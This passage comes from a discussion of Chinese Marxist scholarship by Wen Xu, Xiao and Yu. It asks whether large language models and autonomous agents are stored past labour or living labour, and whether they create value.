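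Wen Xu (2025), in *对象化数智劳动*, quoted Xiao's description of large models as the newest form of objectified labour but distinguished them from living labour. He argued that a model stores the past work of the people who produced its data and is only useless code without living labour. He saw the main contradiction in ownership, because private firms monopolise large models that serve as public infrastructure. In *从大工业到大模型*, published that November, Wen added that a model is a tool of capital and does not create value on its own.

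Wen's point about useless code applies better to a chatbot that waits for each question than to an agent that carries out a whole project from one instruction. If Xiao is right that the boundary between living and stored labour can move, Wen and Yu have to decide which of the two such an agent's work is. Calling it living labour would mean that machines create value, which both of them deny. They can keep their theory by calling it stored labour, but then they treat an agent that completes a freelance project the same way as a loom.
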